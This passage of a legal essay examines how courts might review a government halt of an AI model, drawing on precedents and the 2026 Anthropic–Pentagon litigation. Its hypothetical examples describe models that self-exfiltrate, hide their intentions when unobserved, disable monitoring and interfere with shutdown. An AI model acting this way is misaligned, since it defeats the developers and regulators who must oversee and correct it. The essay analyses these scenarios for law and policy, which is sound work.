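A judge reviewing an AI halt could use a similar standard. The agency would have to describe how this model could lead to the feared harm, support each step with a test, a known incident or reasoning that respected experts accept, and answer the developer's main objection. The judge would accept a lower probability for a larger disaster only after the agency had met these requirements. This order prevents the agency from justifying a halt by claiming an infinite loss in a scenario with no evidence behind it.

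The model that tried to copy itself to an outside server could meet the standard if testers showed that it had the skill to do so, would have network access in ordinary use, and made the attempt without instructions. A claim that some future model might discover a way to ignite the atmosphere would fail because nobody could describe the steps.

A harder case is the argument that a sufficiently capable model would hide its intentions, so good behaviour in tests proves nothing. In that general form, the argument resembles the warnings that the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected, because no result could count against it. It becomes much stronger if researchers have found that the same model, or a closely related one, behaves differently when given signs that it is unobserved, because other researchers could then repeat the experiment.

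One objection to a minimum standard is that it might exclude a real danger that only a few people have noticed. Johnson mentions the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, in which American scientists overlooked a nuclear reaction and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. A court that required an accepted account of the danger before the test would not have found one.

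A warning that is too weak to justify a halt can still justify an investigation. The Bundesverfassungsgericht expected the state to use the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk, even though it would not let one citizen stop the experiment. An AI agency with the power to demand tests could investigate warnings in the same way. If the warning is right, the tests may supply the missing step in its reasoning, and the government can order the halt with evidence that a judge can examine.

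## When the government predicts a threat to national security

Officials who halt a model will often call the danger a threat to national security, as the Commerce Department did in June. Courts can review such a claim, but usually less closely than other claims. Judges have little experience with intelligence or military planning, and the Constitution leaves both mainly to the president and Congress.

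When the government invokes national security, some statutes let it show classified material to the judges but not to the developer, which may then have to answer a report it has never read. Congress also tends to limit court review in this field, as it has in export control law. But judges normally still decide what a statute means, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic depended heavily on the wording of two definitions.

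### Four predictions that courts accepted

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to settle disputes peacefully through international law. Federal law made it a crime to give such a group training or expert advice. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three, reasoning that even peaceful help could give the group legitimacy and free its resources for violence. The government did not have to show that such lessons had ever led to an attack. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a government trying to prevent imminent security harms is "not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, wanted evidence that this kind of teaching would actually help terrorists.

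In *Kaspersky v. DHS* (2018), a Russian antivirus company challenged a law that banned federal agencies from using its products. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and US officials feared that the Russian government would exploit that access, with or without the company's consent. Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress was protecting government networks against a possible intrusion, which it could do without finding the company guilty of anything.

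In *China Telecom v. FCC* (2022), the same court let the Federal Communications Commission end a Chinese state-owned carrier's right to operate in the United States. The commission relied largely on what the Chinese government could make the carrier do. But it also found that the carrier had broken promises to US security agencies, so the commission's case did not rest on prediction alone.

The Supreme Court went furthest in accepting such a prediction in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market, partly because China might collect data on the app's 170 million US users. The Court unanimously upheld the law, considering the fear a reasonable inference from the evidence even if China had not yet used the app in that way.

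The last two decisions would help a government that halted an AI model, because they allowed officials to stop a service, not just stop buying it. But in all three technology cases, a foreign adversary had power over the company. The companies also had more warning than an emergency halt would give. The commission took about a year and a half to act against China Telecom, and the TikTok law gave the owner about nine months to sell.

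### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic is an American company, and nobody claimed that a foreign power controlled it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" clause to the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

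On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on X.

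The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, though Anthropic had never done either.

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the decision on the Xinjiang spinning mill, wrote for the majority.

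| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None over a model already in use | Training shapes each new version |
| Past refusals by Claude | No sign of malice or negligence | Evidence that Claude might not do what the Pentagon needed |
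| Reason for the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

### What each statute required officials to predict

Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read these words as describing covert acts. Arguing openly about a contract is not covert, so the government had to show why Anthropic might turn to sabotage. She found no "articulable basis" for believing that it would.

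The 2018 act applies to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things. Katsas gave both verbs their ordinary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. The majority considered the company's good intentions irrelevant because the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

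This made the government's task much easier. It had to predict that Anthropic would limit what Claude did, which Anthropic openly said it would do, rather than predict secret sabotage.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both courts could therefore be right about their own statutes, even though they reached opposite results about the same company.

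The same thing could happen with a halt. If a statute covered a model that "evades the control" of its developer, officials would have to predict that a model would escape supervision. If it instead covered a model that "acts contrary to its developer's intentions", they could point to things models already do fairly often, and might win without offering evidence about a catastrophe.

### Whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude

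Michael's memorandum described a sudden failure in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered with declarations from two executives, and the government produced no evidence to rebut them. The company supplies the model but cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model once it is in use, or shut it down. A model in use also does not change by itself. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before anyone relied on it.

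By the time Lin decided the case, the government had stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to adopt a new version, so the danger was not urgent. The government also had not explained why its own tests would fail to detect the tampering.

The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to future versions of the AI. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", and Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An army that depends on AI will need newer models, and the company that trains them decides how they behave.

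Lin was right that no evidence supported the dramatic scenario in the memorandum. The majority was also right that a customer who needs regular updates depends on the supplier, but the danger from that dependence develops more slowly than the one Michael described. The Pentagon could have reduced it by testing each update more thoroughly or by moving to another supplier under ordinary purchasing rules.

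Both statutes require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found only standard phrases, with no sign that anyone had considered an alternative. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" and avoid a detailed inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. If judges took the same view of a halt, the developer would gain little by offering to cut the model's internet access instead. A court could fairly object that dropping one supplier harms the public less than switching a model off for everybody, so officials should investigate the alternatives more carefully before ordering a halt.

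### The "black box" argument

Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

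Lin accepted that such models are opaque but asked how Anthropic's differed from others. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, mainly because of the company's statements in the press.

A developer fighting a halt could use her objection. Every advanced model is opaque, so opacity cannot explain why the government stopped one and left its rivals running. An agency would need evidence about the particular model, such as a test in which that model disabled its monitoring and similar models did not.

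If nobody can read a model's aims directly, the developer's good test results are less reassuring than they would be for an ordinary program, where engineers can inspect the code. The agency could make that argument, but it would have to say what the existing tests were likely to miss.

### What earlier refusals proved

The feared sabotage had never occurred, but Claude had sometimes declined to do what government users asked. The D.C. Circuit majority relied heavily on these refusals. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that these restrictions had blocked government tasks "on more than one occasion".

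Lin examined one of these episodes in detail. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The record did not suggest that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness.

The courts also disagreed about a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny reports that news articles in the court file identified it as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The majority thought the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

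The refusals are good evidence that Claude may decline a task, but poor evidence that Anthropic would secretly damage a military system, because a safeguard that openly blocks a scientist's question is working as its maker said it would. The possibility that Claude would decline a task was enough under the 2018 act, as the majority read it, but section 3252 required something closer to secret sabotage by Anthropic.

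A government defending a halt would cite small incidents as evidence that a catastrophe could happen, so a judge should ask whether each incident and the feared catastrophe would have the same cause. A model's failure to follow an instruction it misread may be weak evidence that a model would hide its actions from its supervisors.

### Reasons that changed

Courts normally accept an agency's stated reason without asking what officials privately wanted, unless the reason is a pretext, invented to cover the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

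Lin found several signs of pretext in the Pentagon's conduct:

- Michael dated his memorandum 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.
- On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".
- On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later his next declaration discussed only updates.
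- Hegseth had threatened to treat the same company as essential to national defence.
- In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

Some of these facts have innocent explanations. A negotiator might keep talking to a supplier he distrusts because a signed contract would remove part of the risk. A government can also need a product while fearing its maker. The change in Michael's account is harder to explain, since it came after the company had described how the technology works.

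Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal, criticised Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

That uncertainty is a sensible reason to change suppliers, and Lin said expressly that the Pentagon could do so. But the uncertainty does not explain why the Pentagon needed to call the company a potential saboteur.

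The D.C. Circuit majority took a different view of the judge's role. According to CCIA, the majority called for "more deference" on assessments of national security. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Lin's approach would be better for reviewing a halt. She checked whether Anthropic could access a deployed model, whether the government tested new versions, and whether officials had given a consistent explanation. A judge can check such facts without military expertise, and Lin left the Pentagon to decide how much risk to accept. But the D.C. Circuit's approach may matter more in practice, because the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have sent every appeal over a halt to that court.

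### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of the 2018 act. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the law's legislative history and the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, the definition covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" (as quoted by CCIA), which excludes a company openly enforcing its contract.

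Henderson also worried that if enforcing an unwelcome restriction makes a company a security risk, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defense secretary's demands or face the same designation.

Her reading seems more natural. Almost every software company controls how its product works and prohibits some uses, so the majority's definition could cover most of the industry. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in the earlier law. That change suggests a wider range of suspects, but it does not show that Congress also wanted to cover honest conduct. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

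On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

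### From a purchasing ban to a halt

Neither ruling decides whether the government may stop a company from running a model. The designations kept Anthropic out of certain government work but did not stop it from training Claude or selling it to the public. The Justice Department told the California court that even Pentagon contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

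Hegseth had gone further in a post on X, barring anyone who did business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute gave him that power, and Lin held that part of the order unlawful. A power over purchasing therefore did not cover even the private dealings of the Pentagon's own contractors, and it would be a very weak basis for ordering a model offline.

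As a customer, the government can reject a product because it dislikes the terms or prefers a rival, without proving that the product is dangerous. When it forbids a company to run a model for anyone, it acts as a regulator and needs a statute authorizing the ban. A judge who let the Pentagon avoid a risky supplier might still demand much better evidence before letting an agency shut down a service that millions of people use.

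The Pentagon also feared a different danger from the one in a loss-of-control case. It worried that Anthropic had too much control over Claude, rather than that nobody had enough. Anthropic's best evidence in California was that a model in use stays the same and its maker cannot access it. That evidence would do little to help a developer if the dangerous tendency was already in the model. It might even help the government, because a developer that cannot access a model cannot switch it off.

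A government lawyer could also quote part of Lin's decision. She recorded as undisputed that AI models, including Claude, can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk rises when the models act with little human supervision. This would help the agency show that misalignment occurs, but not that a particular model is likely to cause a disaster.

The D.C. Circuit's treatment of prediction is the part of its ruling most likely to influence a halt case. The majority let officials act on a risk that had not led to sabotage or a failed operation, and did not ask them to estimate a probability. If Congress passed a halt statute with a similarly broad definition, the government would cite that reasoning first.

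### Punishing a developer for what it says

Courts defer less when the government restricts speech. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's warning in *Humanitarian Law Project* that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". That decision accepted incomplete evidence from the government, but it also supports a developer who claims that officials violated the Constitution.

Anthropic claimed retaliation, so it had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

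The government said it would have made the designation even if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed for several reasons. The Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years and had praised Claude throughout. No one there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" in his announcement, and the memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased.

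The government's lawyers had also said they feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was true, Lin reasoned, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

In the same dispute, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. This is a real disagreement between the courts, because the constitutional rule is the same whichever purchasing statute applies. One reason for it may be that Lin was also reviewing the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contained the most hostile language.

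Lin's findings are more persuasive on the timing. The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon wanted to end the relationship, but it does not explain the order to agencies with no role in defence. The D.C. Circuit did not have to justify that wider order, because its case concerned only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

A few angry remarks would not defeat a halt. In a 2026 case that Lin distinguished, the Ninth Circuit upheld an executive order despite hostile comments in the accompanying talking points, because the order had a legitimate security basis and the government would have issued it anyway. An agency would be in a similar position if it had strong test results from before any public quarrel, but in a weaker one if it ordered the tests only after the developer had criticised it.

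Courts sometimes apply a more lenient test when the government responds to speech by its employees and contractors, because the government has to manage its own work. Lin held that this test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic because they went well beyond managing a contract, and it should not apply to a halt either.

### Stopping publication in advance

The government bears its heaviest burden when it tries to prevent publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it predicted that publication would seriously damage national security. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three.

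All nine justices wrote separately, so the case did not produce one agreed test. Later courts have often used Justice Potter Stewart's, which requires that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". This is much stricter than the pesticide test. A substantial likelihood of harm is not enough, and officials cannot rely on showing only the first steps in a long chain of events that would lead to harm.

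A judge found that the government had met this burden in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act allowed the government to ask a court to block the release of secret data on nuclear weapons, even if a private citizen had worked the data out.

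Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, and the people killed would lose their right to publish along with their lives.

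This case is the closest US example of a court stopping speech because of a catastrophe that had never happened. The government would certainly cite it to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, which, like the article, would be impossible to recall.

The decision is a weak precedent, however. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. The magazine published the article that November. Warren also had a statute that expressly authorised the injunction and a weapon that everyone agreed would work, advantages that a judge in an AI case would lack. His argument about the two mistakes has the same flaw as the infinite-loss calculation, because it could justify silencing almost anyone who writes about a terrible enough weapon.

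### Whether access to a model is speech

US courts have not settled whether a developer exercises free speech when it gives people access to a model. The answer may depend on what the government stops. A research paper explaining how to train a model is plainly speech, but published weights are harder to classify. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer would argue that the same reasoning covers weights, but people cannot read billions of numbers the way they read code.

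It is also unclear whether a hosted model's output is speech, because no person chooses the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves its decisions about content to an AI tool.

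Developers can answer that they train models to follow particular values, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. The D.C. Circuit has described Anthropic as teaching Claude a set of principles in a written "constitution", which would support this argument. But the more control a developer claims over what its model says, the harder it becomes to disclaim responsibility when the model says something dangerous.

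A judge may assume that the First Amendment applies without deciding whether it does, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. The Court then upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A halt based on a model's attempts to escape would fit this test fairly well, because officials would be worried about the model's actions, whatever opinions it expressed. A halt based on the answers a model gives would be harder to defend, particularly if the agency objected to its political views.

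A developer's own statements raise no such uncertainty. If the government halted a model and also forbade the developer to tell the public why, a court would apply something close to the Pentagon Papers test to the ban on speaking, even if the halt itself was lawful.

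## The right to a hearing and the request to suspend the halt

A developer whose model has just gone offline quickly needs a chance to answer the government's evidence and a court order suspending the halt until the case is over. The right to be heard comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. A claim that the government violated this right is constitutional, so it may survive even where export control law rules out ordinary review.

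### Acting first and hearing the company later

The government normally has to hear a company before acting against it, but courts have long made an exception for threats to public health. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a company's warehouse had gone bad and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The company refused, pointing out that the meat would keep for three months in cold storage, which left plenty of time for a hearing.

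The Supreme Court let the city destroy the poultry first. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat. A halted developer is worse off in that it cannot recover its lost sales under the 1946 act, but its model, unlike the poultry, can be put back into use.

Courts now usually use the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much of a hearing someone is owed and when. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the procedure the government used (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without first getting a full hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him because he had been able to see his file and reply in writing beforehand, could have a full hearing later,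 and would receive back payments if he won.

The closest precedent for a halt is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Federal inspectors could shut a coal mine on the spot if it put the public in immediate danger. The Supreme Court upheld the power for reasons that a court could look for in an AI statute:

- The law defined the danger. An inspector could ask whether a rational person would stay exposed to it for as long as the repair would take.
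- A mine owner could ask for temporary relief at once, and the government had to answer within five days.
- The closure lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.
- The owner could then go to court.

Inspectors had made some mistakes, but the Court asked whether the procedure as a whole was fair.

The June order against Anthropic had none of the first three features. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would do much better, although its provisional orders could last 45 days and its definition of danger would be harder to apply than the mining law's. Mine inspectors can see a cracked dam, and they knew what they were trying to prevent, because a coal-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, had collapsed and killed 125 people five years before Congress passed the mining law. Officials who fear losing control of an AI system have no such example,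 so it is more important that the statute clearly list the warning signs.

The *Mathews* test also favours at least a brief hearing, because the developer knows things about the model that the government does not. In the imagined case of the model that tried to copy itself, the developer might explain in a one-hour call that testers had told the model to do so. The call would be almost no burden on the government unless an hour's delay was itself dangerous.

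A government could avoid individual hearings by halting a whole class of models, such as all those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that a property owner had no right to be heard before Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. But if only one company had a model above the threshold, a judge would probably treat the rule as an order against that company.

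### What the 2026 courts counted as urgent

In January 2024, the Pentagon put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on its list of "Chinese military companies." Hesai sued, and that October the Pentagon removed the company and immediately relisted it, partly on new evidence that Hesai had not seen.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai on 18 August 2026. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) explained that the listing damaged the company's reputation and excluded it from some government contracts, and that these harms together entitled it to due process. The Pentagon should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before making a final decision. It could postpone those steps only by showing a "particularized" need.

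The Pentagon argued that a warning would let companies hide their links to foreign governments, for example by moving assets into new entities. Garcia replied that Hesai was publicly traded and already knew it was a target, so it was hard to see what a second warning would change. He contrasted the case with the seizure of a yacht, which its owner could have sailed away, and with the closure of a foreign mission at a volatile moment in international relations.

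Hesai also did not have to prove that a hearing would have changed the result. This would matter to a developer that had never seen the test results and so could not say how it would have answered them.

Nine days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Hesai* in its final ruling for Anthropic. Judge Lin found no urgency that excused the lack of notice. The Pentagon had worked under the disputed terms for more than a year and had allowed six months to remove Claude from its systems. Lin thought a hearing would have been useful because Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding of the technology behind the main fear in the Pentagon's memorandum.

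The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, in the case under the 2018 act. That act normally requires notice and a chance to respond first, but an agency head may delay both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

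Anthropic disputes both the timing and the quality of that opportunity. In its petition for a rehearing, the company argues that Hegseth skipped steps Congress had required, according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon made a further decision in June, three months after the designation. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026) reported that Anthropic called this decision cursory and contradictory. Anthropic objected in particular to the claim that the designation had never depended on whether the company could access its models after delivery.

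The two outcomes are hard to reconcile. One possible distinction is that the 2018 act expressly allows late notice, while the law in *Hesai* did not mention notice. But Lin pointed out that complying with a statute is not enough to satisfy the Constitution. Her view of the facts is also more convincing, because if there was time to wait six months for a replacement supplier, there was probably also time to wait a few days for a letter.

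A government that feared loss of control might have a better reason to act without warning. A developer that expected a halt could publish the weights or move them abroad, much as the yacht's owner could have sailed away. If the model handles the company's email and has access to its servers, it could also process the government's warning before any employee acted on it. Under *Hesai*, officials would need evidence that such a risk was realistic with this developer or model, such as a test in which the model interfered with a shutdown after receiving a message about it. Even then, they could telephone a few senior staff, cut off the model's network access, and hold the hearing the next day.

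### Evidence the developer may not see

Some of the government's evidence against a model may be secret. The leading case on this problem is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon with sites near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, objected on security grounds. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell, and neither he nor the committee told the company what the evidence was.

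The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges read that bar as not covering the fairness of the procedure. That reading could help a developer fighting an export order.

Ralls had also completed the purchase without seeking the committee's advance approval, which was voluntary. The government argued that Ralls had therefore accepted the risk, but the court disagreed. By the same reasoning, a developer that declined the voluntary review in the executive order of June 2026 should not lose its right to a hearing.

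The rule in *Ralls* helps a developer only to the extent that the unclassified part of the file is informative. If a halt depends on the classified benchmark that the executive order created, the developer might receive one paragraph and learn from it only that its model had exceeded a threshold. The developer could not tell whether the testers had used the right version of the model or had left out its usual safeguards.

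Officials have a good reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass the tests. That reason does not apply to the whole file, so the government could hand over the record of what the model did in the tests that alarmed officials and withhold the questions it plans to reuse. A judge could read the rest of the file in private.

Security clearances offer another way around the problem. Judge Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (N.D. Cal. 2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. An agency would struggle to explain why cleared employees of such a company could work on classified projects but not see the evidence against their own model. A small developer with no cleared staff would need a cleared outside lawyer or expert.

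Secrecy was not a real obstacle in Anthropic's own case. The government filed its whole administrative record on the court's public docket.

### The four questions before a stay

A right to a hearing does not put the model back online. For that, the developer has to ask the court for a stay or a preliminary injunction. The tests for the two are very similar. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a case about a man from Cameroon fighting deportation, the Supreme Court listed the questions for a stay:

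1. Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
2. Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
3. Would a stay seriously harm the other side?
4. What does the public interest require?

In deciding whether to suspend the halt, a court gives the most weight to whether the applicant is likely to win its case and whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a suspension. A mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. The court also considers harm to the other parties and the public interest, which it treats as one question when the government is the opposing party.

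Anthropic asked two courts for interim relief in March 2026 and received opposite answers within two weeks.

| | California, 26 March | D.C. Circuit, 8 April |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to win | Yes, on free speech, due process and the limits of the statute | Not decided |
| Irreparable harm | Lost business, damaged reputation and continuing violations of constitutional rights | Some, mostly financial |
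| Government and public interest | Favoured Anthropic, because the Pentagon could still stop using Claude | Favoured the government during a military conflict |
| Result | Injunction | No stay, but a faster timetable |

In California, Anthropic showed that three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed. Its finance chief expected the company to lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026. The government replied that an injunction would leave a hostile company's model in the government's security systems. Lin answered that her order would not require the Pentagon to use Claude. She set Anthropic's bond at $100 because she saw no evidence that the injunction would cost the government anything. She put the order on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal.

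The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses even if it won. But the judges thought the losses were limited. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told his staff that the company's app had risen to second in the app store.

The judges weighed this against the burden on the military, which would have had to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a conflict if they had granted a stay. They described what Anthropic faced as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later, so Anthropic lost the motion without a ruling on the strength of its case.

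The courts therefore disagreed about what interim relief would require the Pentagon to do. This was partly because only Lin's case included the bans on the rest of the government and on private companies, which had little to do with running a war.

Even in Washington, the government sometimes loses at this stage when it invokes national security. On 7 August Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court there stopped the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company. He found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

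### Suspending a halt over loss of control

A developer asking a court to suspend a loss-of-control halt would easily meet the requirement of irreparable harm. It could not recover its lost sales, and if the halt had also closed its consumer business, it would not have the growing consumer business that Anthropic had in April. Its customers' losses would also count as part of the public interest.

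The developer would find it harder to show that it was likely to win. In the first week nobody would have repeated the government's tests, so the judge would have one set of results and two explanations of them. Under export law the developer would also have to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers.

The main difficulty is the public interest. Lin could protect Anthropic without making the Pentagon use Claude, but a court that suspends a halt lets the model run, which is what the government fears.

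The developer would argue that its losses are certain and the public's are speculative. It could cite *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because it might injure whales. The Navy said it had trained in those waters for 40 years without one documented injury. The Supreme Court lifted the limits and held that the possibility of irreparable harm is not enough to justify them.

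That rule applies to whoever asks the court for help, though, and here that is the developer. *Winter* also helps the government because the Court gave great weight to naval officers' predictions about how the limits would affect their training. A judge could give similar weight to an agency's prediction about a model if the agency had the expertise to make it.

Judge Posner, who tried to put a price on the end of the world, also proposed a formula for interim orders in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Applied to a halt, a judge would suspend it only if

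*P* × *D* > (1 − *P*) × *G*

where *P* is the developer's chance of winning the case, *D* is what it loses if the judge wrongly leaves the halt in place, and *G* is what the public loses if the judge wrongly lifts it.

Suppose the developer has a 70 percent chance of winning and the halt would cost it $1 billion. The left side is then $700 million, and the judge should refuse the stay if *G* is more than about $2.3 billion. For a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, *G* exceeds that amount when the chance of the disaster during the lawsuit is more than about one in 4,300. So a developer that will probably win its case would still lose its motion if the judge put the risk at one in 4,000.

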